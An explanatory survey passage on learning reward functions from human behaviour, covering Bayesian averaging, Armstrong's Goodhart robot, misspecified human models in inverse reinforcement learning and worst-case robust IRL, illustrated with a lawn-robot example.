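Most reward models for language models still produce a single score with no measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two common ways of adding one. An ensemble trains several predictors and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty, while a Laplace approximation estimates a posterior around one trained network. The size of the underlying language model and the choice of starting network affected performance most, and most earlier work would have performed better starting from a network already tuned for reward modelling. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) computes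 a posterior over the reward while the model is in use, from a few examples of a particular user's preferences.

### Armstrong's left-right robot

Even if an agent computes its posterior perfectly, it is an open question whether it should act on the average. One worry is that a hypothesis only slightly more probable than the alternative can determine everything the agent does. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that stands between two squares. Under one reward function, each turn in the left square is worth 1, and under the other, each turn in the right square is worth 1. The robot gives the first a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, and it can learn nothing more. To maximise expected value, it goes left and stays there for ever.

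Armstrong argues that this policy is optimal, although it looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law. Suppose an owner wants the robot on the right but doesn't yet know which square the robot will think is the likelier preference. If the two squares are equally likely to be favored, a robot that commits to the likelier one gives this owner everything half the time and nothing otherwise. A robot that keeps moving back and forth between the squares spends half its turns in the middle and only a quarter on the right. The owner should therefore accept the lopsided policy in advance, and so should an owner who wants the robot on the left. One of them has a reason to object only after learning the probabilities.

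Comparing the lopsided policy with shuttling makes it look better than it is. A robot that spent the first half of its time on the left and the second half on the right would lose only one turn switching sides, and would give either owner almost exactly half the possible reward. Armstrong's example shows that a robot can ignore the less likely reward function without lowering the average reward, but not that doing so raises it much.

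The example also depends on a symmetry between the two reward functions, and Armstrong thinks people fear Goodhart's law because they know this symmetry usually fails. The true reward function may start with too low a probability, since learning methods often favour simple hypotheses and what people care about is probably more complicated than the proxies that compete with it. Suppose the designer of the lawn robot gives A a prior of 0.9 because "the grass doesn't matter" is the simpler idea. The robot then crosses before it has seen its owner do anything. If the true reward function isn't among the hypotheses at all, averaging can't recover it. Armstrong considers this the most important of the problems and the hardest to rule out.

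The true reward function may also be harder to satisfy than the other candidates. Helping people flourish is difficult, but increasing a variable meant to measure flourishing may be easy, so an agent that averages over both puts its effort into the variable. Armstrong proposes rescaling all the reward functions to a common range. He acknowledges that every standard method introduces small distortions, but on the lawn the distortion is large enough to change the action. If the best action in each column scores 1 and the worst 0, the robot prefers crossing to going round once P(A) exceeds 0.68, rather than 0.8 with the original figures. A robot with w at 0.5 has a P(A) of 0.7 after one crossing, so it would now cross. The rescaling has removed the information that owner B has more at stake, with 13 points between the best and worst actions compared with 7 for owner A.

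Even very mild diminishing returns change the conclusion. Suppose that after n turns in a square, a further turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1), which is still about an eighth of a point after a thousand turns. Armstrong shows that a robot that discounts the future at all will keep returning to both squares forever, as long as it gives each reward function some probability. The value of another turn on the left eventually falls so low that even an unlikely reward on the right is worth moving for. Human values seem closer to this, since twice as much friendship would hardly make up for a world without fun. One reader of the essay objected that the rate of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that getting it wrong would bring back a milder form of the problem.

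How well averaging works also depends heavily on whether the agent can satisfy both reward functions at once. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 a turn under the left-hand reward function and 0.5 under the right-hand one. It averages 0.60, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot chooses this compromise. Going round the lawn is a similar compromise, and it has the highest average at any P(A) between 0.2 and 0.8, so a small error in the probabilities usually does no harm. When the reward functions are antagonistic, averaging can lead the agent to act against one of them. In another variant, a square is worth 1.5 under the left-hand reward function and −0.1 under the right-hand one. It averages 0.70, so the robot goes there even though this leaves the second owner worse off than if it had never moved.

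### Agents that can still learn

Armstrong's robot can't find out which reward function is true. In a comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that an agent that can find this out almost always does worse if it optimises the most likely or the expected reward function as a proxy. Armstrong agreed that things go wrong when an agent in a learning process acts as though it isn't in one.

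Suppose the robot will receive a message after ten turns revealing which square counts. The best plan is to go left now and change sides if the right square turns out to count. An agent that had settled on the mean reward function, with 0.501 for the left square and 0.499 for the right, would stay on the left regardless. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem has the same limitation, because it compares only policies that respond to the current situation, not those that also respond to what the agent has learnt. An agent that plans for its own future learning is still maximising expected value, so Shah's point is an objection to freezing the average, not to the Bayesian rule.

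Planning of this kind is very demanding. In an assistance game, a machine helps a person towards a goal that only the person knows. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier attempts at such games handled around ten possible goals or fewer, while theirs has more than 10^400. Their assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location and predicts the person's next action, and a search through possible futures uses both to choose the assistant's move. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the person broke one.

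With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper placed about 3%. Real participants rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7, and an expert human helper's at 4.0.

The assistant is uncertain about the goal but relies on a single human model, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose from eight candidates. Their approximately Boltzmann-rational candidate was the worst predictor of what people did. After five minutes it had finished 96% of a house, while people had finished 42%. The candidate they chose, which combines planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions, had finished 44%.

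Conversational assistants have to handle goals that nobody has listed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language, and adds or drops goals as the conversation goes on. This makes it less of a problem if the true goal is missing at the start, but the agent still has to generate it at some point. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also represents what the user wants in ordinary language, but replaces the Boltzmann-rational formula with a language model prompted to act as the user. The experiments use the same prompt to simulate the user, given the true intent, and to predict the user's behavior, given an intent the agent is considering. The simulated users therefore behave much as the agent assumes they will.

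## When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose the robot's owner is perverse, and picks the worse of crossing and going round nine times in ten. If this owner doesn't mind wheels on the lawn (A), they cross with probability 0.1. If they mind a great deal (B), they cross with probability 0.9. A robot that knows this and sees its owner cross calculates

P(A | crossed) = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

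With an attentive owner, the same crossing gave 0.9, so a robot that maximises expected value would have driven over the grass. Now it leaves the load where it is.

Few people are like this, but the robot can't find that out by watching. An attentive owner who doesn't mind and a perverse owner who does mind both cross nine times in ten, so every record of behaviour is equally likely under the two descriptions. If the robot starts with probability p that its owner is attentive and 1 − p that they are perverse, P(A) is 0.1 + 0.8p after one crossing. After years in which the owner crosses on nine mornings out of ten, P(A) settles at p, the probability of attentiveness that the designer entered.

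### Any behaviour fits any reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the same problem arises for every person and every reward function. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, their term for a human model. They assume that the machine already has the person's exact policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function that together produce that policy.

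Their first theorem is that every reward function can be part of such a split. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the person in more environments doesn't change this, although it does resolve some of the ambiguity that remains when the human model is known.

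To show how much regret this ignorance can cause, Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Comparing a reward function with its negation shows why. Negating column A of the lawn table makes crossing worth −10, going round −7 and stopping −3. Crossing then has a regret of 0 under A and 7 under the negation, going round has 3 and 4, and stopping has 7 and 0. Each pair adds up to 7, the difference in value between the best and worst actions, so the larger regret in each pair is at least 3.5.

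Scientists also face data that fit endless explanations, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy in its most general form, which measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They find that three absurd explanations are very simple by this measure.

| Planner | Reward function | The person it describes |
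|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything they do and always errs |

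Any pair that fits the person fully describes their behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each pair in the table is that description plus a few lines of code, so it is about as short as a fitting pair can be.

The true pair also has a double. Reverse the sign of the true reward function, and add an instruction to the planner to reverse it back before planning. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly any longer, so a preference for simplicity can't separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. (An agent that plans for the worst and admits both can guarantee itself no more than zero.)

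Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is a good deal more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human error is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's irrationality would have to specify every such effect. The conjecture is plausible but not necessary to the argument, because the double alone stops simplicity from identifying the true pair. The results do require a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single symbol, but only if they already knew the pair.

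People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions because no observation of behaviour could supply them. One such assumption in the Boltzmann-rational formula is that the parameter b is never negative. A negative b would describe a perverse person, but behaviour depends only on b multiplied by the reward function, so changing the sign of both doesn't change behaviour. A designer who requires b to be positive is making the very reasonable assumption that people tend towards what they want, but this assumption doesn't come from the data.

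### Why more data does not correct the error

A robot that considers both attentive and perverse owners will always remain uncertain, but if it considers only a wrong model of its owner, it becomes certain while still being mistaken.

This happened with the owner who minded about the grass but crossed it every morning out of habit, and it happens even if the habit is much weaker. If that owner crosses on only 60 of 100 mornings, and the robot again has only the attentive model, crossings still outnumber walks round the lawn by 20. The odds for A are then 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to one.

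The attentive model predicts about 90 crossings under A and about 10 under B. The actual 60 fits both poorly, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and A fits less badly. The logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of observations, in favour of whichever hypothesis predicts the behaviour better. If the human model is wrong, that hypothesis may be wrong about what the owner wants. Observing more mornings would give the robot a more precise estimate of how often its owner crosses, but no information about why.

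A designer who compared the predictions with the record would notice this error, because 60 crossings is ten standard deviations below the 90 that A predicts. But if the owner crossed on 90 mornings out of habit, the record would match A's prediction exactly and the designer would notice nothing wrong.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

These examples use extreme errors, so they leave open whether a nearly correct human model is good enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the three standard models tolerate. With unlimited data, their learner identifies the person's policy and picks a reward function that would produce it if the human model were correct. They then ask whether this reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

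| Human model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | Fails even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong value of b |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person weighs reward against keeping their behaviour random) | Some, under a condition with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

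The attentive owner doesn't follow the Boltzmann-rational formula but does take the better option most often. A learner that assumed b = 1 would infer from nine-to-one odds that the two options differ by about 2.2 points, whether the real gap was 3 points or 12. It would learn which option the owner prefers but not how strongly. With a perverse owner, it would get the preference backwards.

The theorem's tolerance for a wrong b seems to conflict with the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, in which assuming the wrong value raised regret. The theorem assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can compensate for the error by rescaling the reward function. The lawn robot can't rescale its reward function, because its only hypotheses are A and B, and their stakes are fixed.

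None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount rate (how much less later rewards count) or the dynamics (what actions lead to). Skalse and Abate at first supposed that small errors in either would cause only small errors in the result. To check this, they needed to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any preferences, and two reward functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign have opposite preferences even though their numbers are almost the same.

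Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions with STARC. It removes anything from each function that doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every reward, scales what is left to a standard size, and takes half the distance between the results. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically are at distance 0, two that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1, and unrelated ones are at about 0.5. If the lawn example is treated as a single decision among three actions, A and B are 0.96 apart. They rank the three actions in opposite orders, but the distance is below 1 because both rank going round above tossing a coin between crossing and stopping.

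By this measure, even a tiny error in the discount rate rules out any guarantee better than 0.5. Suppose a person values the next step's reward at 0.90 of its face value, and can reach a destination directly or through a stopover. If the reward for going to the stopover rises by 900 and the reward for leaving it falls by 1,000, the change is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0 to this person, so their behaviour doesn't change. A machine that assumes 0.91 values the change at −10, which may be enough to make it avoid the stopover. Scaling up both amounts can make this discrepancy arbitrarily large, so the person's behaviour is compatible with reward functions that would lead the machine to opposite choices.

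A wrong model of the dynamics has a similar effect. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might land directly to the right or on either diagonal, with equal probability. The average reward is 1 if every landing earns 1, and also if landing directly to the right earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2, so a person on this floor would treat the two reward functions the same. A machine that believes the floor isn't slippery would expect the step to earn 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

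A third theorem concerns behaviour that differs slightly from what the human model predicts. In any model where small changes in the reward function cause only small changes in behaviour, such as the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, an arbitrarily small difference in behaviour can correspond to reward functions almost 1 apart. With b = 1, an owner who prefers crossing by 0.1 points crosses 52.5% of the time, and one who prefers going round by 0.1 points crosses 47.5% of the time, so a small error about an owner's habits can reverse the inferred preference.

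In that last case, an owner with a tenth of a point at stake hardly suffers from the mistake, but STARC treats it as a complete reversal because the metric ignores scale. The discount example is more serious, but it requires large rewards that happen to cancel, so a prior that made such rewards very improbable would reduce the danger. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, meaning one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, and that restricting the set of reward functions might restore some guarantees. However, the restricted set must still contain the true reward function, which the designer doesn't know.

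### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they begin with a negative result. They measure the error in a human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. For any set of observations in a task with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error.

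In their illustration, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the machine observes one choice. A parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person follows the Boltzmann-rational formula, except that when θ is almost 0 they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the number the machine observed. The interval can be so narrow that the exception barely changes their overall behaviour. If the observed number is close to 1, the machine infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0.

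This person's quirk has to fall exactly on the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. They therefore look for a condition that excludes such cases, and find one in strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as a reward parameter rises, an option that has begun to lose favour never regains it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

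average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model

where c is larger the more sharply the probabilities of the person's choices respond to the reward parameters. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound on the error in the reward. The condition is not universal, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. The attentive owner on the lawn violates it too, because their error rate stays at one in ten however much the stakes change.

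The bound also covers people with a wrong discount rate, for whom Skalse and Abate found no useful guarantee. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which excludes pairs with cancelling rewards in advance. They admit that this assumption is strong, and Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate it. The bound can also be very loose. For a person who misjudges how the environment works, the error in the human model is at most the size of the misjudgement multiplied by

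2 × number of actions × largest reward ÷ (1 − discount factor)²

With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 100,000, so even a slight misjudgement allows for a very large error.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than that figure, because in every case a small error in the human model went with a small error in the inferred reward. The researchers simulated people in three gridworlds where 30% of moves went astray. Some of these people underestimated how often that happened, and others were short-sighted. The researchers also simulated pilots in three versions of the video game Lunar Lander, where the machine had to infer the location of the landing pad. These pilots misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly.

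They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the group, then inferred the reward using human models that mixed near-optimal play with this program in varying proportions. The inferred reward became more accurate as the program's share of the model increased. The test supports the claim that better models help, but it only improved the models by moving them directly from near-optimal play toward the correct model. A researcher improving a human model by hand could correct one bias and introduce another.

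### Options the person never had

A human model also includes an assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and higher prices.

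Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were wrong about which options a person had considered, using four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The median regret, compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, was zero, so the wrong assumption often made no difference to the robot's route. The worst cases arose when the real and assumed options overlapped only in part and the best option was one that only the robot thought was available. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for what they want, so the robot infers that they want the opposite. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the place to stop. The robot thought they had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Its regret was 0.666, where the goal was worth 2.

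Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, ask whether it is safer for a robot to overestimate or underestimate the options a person has. In their example, an unpractised person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and can't avoid spilling three quarters of it. If the robot thinks the person could have kept the cup upright, it concludes that the person wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that overestimates the person's options may become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing.

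In the lawn example, suppose a van was blocking the way round on the morning the owner crossed. A robot that didn't notice the van raises P(A) to 0.9 and crosses, with a regret of 13 points if B is true. Now suppose there was no van. A robot that wrongly assumes the way round was blocked keeps P(A) at 0.5 and goes round, with a regret of 3 points if A is true.

The two studies differ on when a robot becomes overconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this happens when the robot assumes the person had too many options, whereas in simulations by Freedman and colleagues it tended to happen when the robot assumed too few. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, while the simulated robots allowed for noise in the person's choices, so neither result establishes what happens in general. However, both studies find that serious harm occurs when a robot assumes someone had a better option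 than they did.

Jonnavittula and Losey turned their result into a method that compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as the same movement with small slips or fewer joystick commands. Ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks they could not demonstrate properly. The method inferred the intended reward more accurately than standard Bayesian IRL, which learned to copy the students' flawed movements.

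### Predictable irrationality

Irrational behaviour can be as informative as rational behaviour. A robot that knows its owner is perverse learns as much from one crossing as a robot that knows its owner is attentive, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.5. The robot learns nothing only when the owner is absent-minded, which corresponds to 0.5.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some biases make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, provided the machine models them correctly. In one simulation, a driver with one of four reward functions approaches a merge. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way under all four. One who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, so the machine can tell whether they care that much. The machine learned almost nothing from observing the far-sighted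 driver (an information gain of 0.004), but it learned about as much from the short-sighted one as from the answer to an even-odds yes-or-no question (0.696). Noise can help for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person's choices show only which option is better, but a Boltzmann-rational person's error rate also shows how much better it is.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases and had the machine treat them all as Boltzmann-rational. The machine's inferences were worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Modelling the right kind of bias often beat the Boltzmann-rational assumption even when the assumed strength was wrong, and for short-sighted people, even the wrong formula for short-sightedness was an improvement.

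Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so there is nothing to check the machine's answer against. Experiments with real people usually avoid this problem by assigning a goal, such as landing on the pad or keeping the coffee upright. These experiments can show how well a machine handles people's clumsiness and misjudgement, but not whether it would recognise what people want when nobody has assigned them a goal.

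The same difficulty affects attempts to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the human model and the reward function in two steps, and ran into significant practical problems. According to Chan and colleagues, the method improved very little on the Boltzmann-rational assumption, a result that Shah's team blamed on the neural network they used for planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any such method needs an assumption from outside the data. A designer can assume that people are close to noisily rational, or can train the human model on tasks where the reward function is already known, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate b. The second approach assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue an assigned goal as when they pursue their own.

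## Planning for the worst reward function that fits the evidence

Robust inverse reinforcement learning does without the probabilities that Bayesian methods give to reward functions, and treats planning as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function that makes this policy do worst, from the set S that the designer's assumptions and the demonstrations allow:

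choose π to maximise min over R in S of V(π, R)

Let S be the set of reward functions that fit the evidence, and let V(π, R) be the expected total reward of policy π if R is the true reward function. The agent applies maximin to whole policies, choosing the π whose lowest V(π, R) across all R in S is highest. Its choice depends on which reward functions S contains and on whether it compares policies by V itself or by the gain in V over some baseline.

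### Matching the demonstrator

The early methods assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as a car's lane or whether it is touching another car. The designer lists the features but doesn't know the weights. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in situation s and w is the list of weights, the reward is the weighted sum w·φ(s). The value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore have the same value whatever the weights are.

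Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a guarantee. Suppose the agent's feature totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's totals, μ_E. Then for any weights of length 1 or less,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the length of a vector, and the first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The agent does as well as the demonstrator, to within ε, whichever weights the adversary picks, so it doesn't need to learn which weights are right.

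In the lawn example, the values under A and B can serve as the two features. Crossing then has totals of (10, −10), going round (7, 2) and stopping (3, 3). An owner who crosses nine times in ten and otherwise goes round has totals of (9.7, −8.8). A robot that does the same gets 9.7 if A is true and −8.8 if B is true, as the owner does.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by building a list of policies. At each step, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is below ε, at which point some random mixture of the listed policies matches the demonstrator. The number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee grows with the number of features, not situations. In a driving simulator, the algorithm reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes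 of driving, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

Matching feature totals means that the agent does almost as well as the demonstrator and also almost as badly. Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, changed the game so that the agent could do better. Their agent maximises its worst-case gain over the demonstrator:

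choose π to maximise min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

The adversary may use only weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. The designer therefore has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters.

The agent can always achieve a worst-case gain over the demonstrator of at least zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best worst-case gain is the same if the adversary chooses the weights first, and the best policy for any fixed weights is at least as good as the demonstrator's. The gain is above zero when some policy, or mixture of policies, has more of every feature than the demonstrator's.

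Suppose the lawn owner crosses half the time and otherwise leaves the load where it is, for totals of (6.5, −3.5). A robot that crosses one time in three and otherwise goes round gets (8, −2). It scores 1.5 points more than the owner under A, under B and under any weighted average of the two.

Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

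| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

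Given demonstrations from the bad driver, Syed and Schapire's method produced the same driving behavior as it did with no demonstrations. Its improvement over that driver came from the signs of the reward weights, which the designer had supplied.

### Using demonstrations to restrict the adversary

Both of these games score the agent by its gain over the demonstrator, and the adversary can choose any weights of the permitted form. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) used the demonstrations to restrict the adversary to weights under which the demonstrator's policy comes within ε of the best possible value. Their agent also maximises its worst-case value rather than its worst-case gain over the demonstrator.

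In their example, a demonstrator takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If ε is 25, the set contains both reward functions, because the demonstrator falls at most 20 short of the best route. Syed and Schapire's rule keeps to the top route, since switching would lose 10 under the first reward function. The rule that Huang and colleagues use selects the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

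Their practical algorithm plays the game repeatedly. In each round, the agent computes the best policy for the sum of the adversary's earlier reward functions, plus random noise. The adversary picks from the set the reward function that is worst for the agent's earlier policies, again with noise. At the end, the agent chooses at random among the policies it has computed. After T rounds, the algorithm's guarantee falls short of the true maximin value by an amount proportional to 1/√T, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm settled after about 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on a desktop computer.

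In one experiment, the demonstrator crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that included a fifth. The demonstrations gave no information about the fifth type, so the adversary could always give it the lowest weight allowed. Over 100 runs, the agent avoided it completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the demonstrator. A comparison agent that gave the fifth type a random weight often drove over it. When a tenth of all moves went in a random direction, the cautious agent kept further away from the unknown terrain but sometimes ended up on it.

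A second experiment shows that this caution can make an agent miss rewards. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, on a track with two marked zones. It lost 2 points for each step in the blue zone and gained 2 for each step in the yellow zone, but it knew neither figure. When it had demonstrations only from an expert who had encountered the blue zone, it avoided both zones. It began to enter the yellow zone only after seeing demonstrations from a second expert who had encountered that zone.

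In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the evidence is a reward function that a designer wrote for a different environment. The robot plans for the worst of several reward functions that could explain what the designer wrote. This makes it avoid lava that the designer forgot to mention, but it would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention.

### Feasible sets without an optimal demonstrator

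Recent papers call S the feasible set and build it from many kinds of evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a set of reward functions for each piece of feedback. The set for a demonstration contains those that make the behaviour optimal or nearly so, and the set for a comparison contains those that rank the two options in the stated order. The feasible set is the overlap of all these sets. The agent chooses whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set, and the method reports how large that loss could be. In planning problems, the loss is regret.

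In Lazzati and Metelli's illustration, the task is to estimate how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers one way of driving to another. The true figure is 0.39, and six pieces of feedback are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the middle of that range, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary value from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which way of driving Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli accept that some problems have no satisfactory robust answer. The designer then has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

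Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several imperfect demonstrators. The designer declares a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible value, and the feasible set contains only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can contain only reward functions that favour the truly best policy, even if no demonstrator is close to that policy, as long as the demonstrators together rule out enough alternatives.

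They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal according to the learnt reward function. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward function to all the data together, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five software tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

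Kim and colleagues pick the reward function in their set under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor policy by the most, instead of planning for the worst one. They need a rule like this because the set always contains a constant reward function, which gives everything the same reward and makes every policy optimal. Under that function no policy gains anything over any baseline, so no policy's worst-case gain can be above zero. The constant function also keeps the set from ever being empty, so the designer can't discover wrong limits by finding an empty set.

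### Where the guarantee stops

Worst-case guarantees hold because, if the true reward function is in the set S, the true result can't be worse than the worst result over S. This reasoning fails if the true reward function is outside S. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about the classic methods, which assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. The guarantee can weaken gradually, however. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is always close to some weighted sum of the features, the agent's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest discrepancy.

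The size of the set is harder to get right. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits exclude none of the reward functions they want to recover. If the designer doesn't know the limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. But the designer is still supplying a number about people's mistakes that the demonstrations don't contain, as with b in the Boltzmann-rational formula.

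In the lawn example, the owner who crosses nine times in ten and otherwise goes round falls 0.3 points short of the best value under A (9.7 against 10) and 11.8 points short under B (−8.8 against 3). Suppose A and B are the only candidates. If the limit on this shortfall is 1, the feasible set contains only A, so the robot crosses. This loses 13 points if the owner minds and crosses only out of habit. If the limit is 12, the set contains both A and B, so the robot stops, which loses 7 points if A is true. The robot avoids the first mistake only if the limit is at least 11.8, and the demonstrations then rule out neither candidate.

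A wide enough set contains some reward function R along with its negation −R. This happens, for example, if the designer admits every human model that fits the behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Let g be the gain of policy π over a baseline π₀ when R is true:

g = V(π, R) − V(π₀, R), so the gain under −R is −g

worst-case gain ≤ min(g, −g) = −|g| ≤ 0

The baseline's gain over itself is always 0, so no policy can have a better worst-case gain, and any policy whose value under R differs from the baseline's has a worse one. If the lawn robot considers A and its negation, and the baseline is stopping, the worst-case gain is −7 for crossing, −4 for going round and 0 for stopping.

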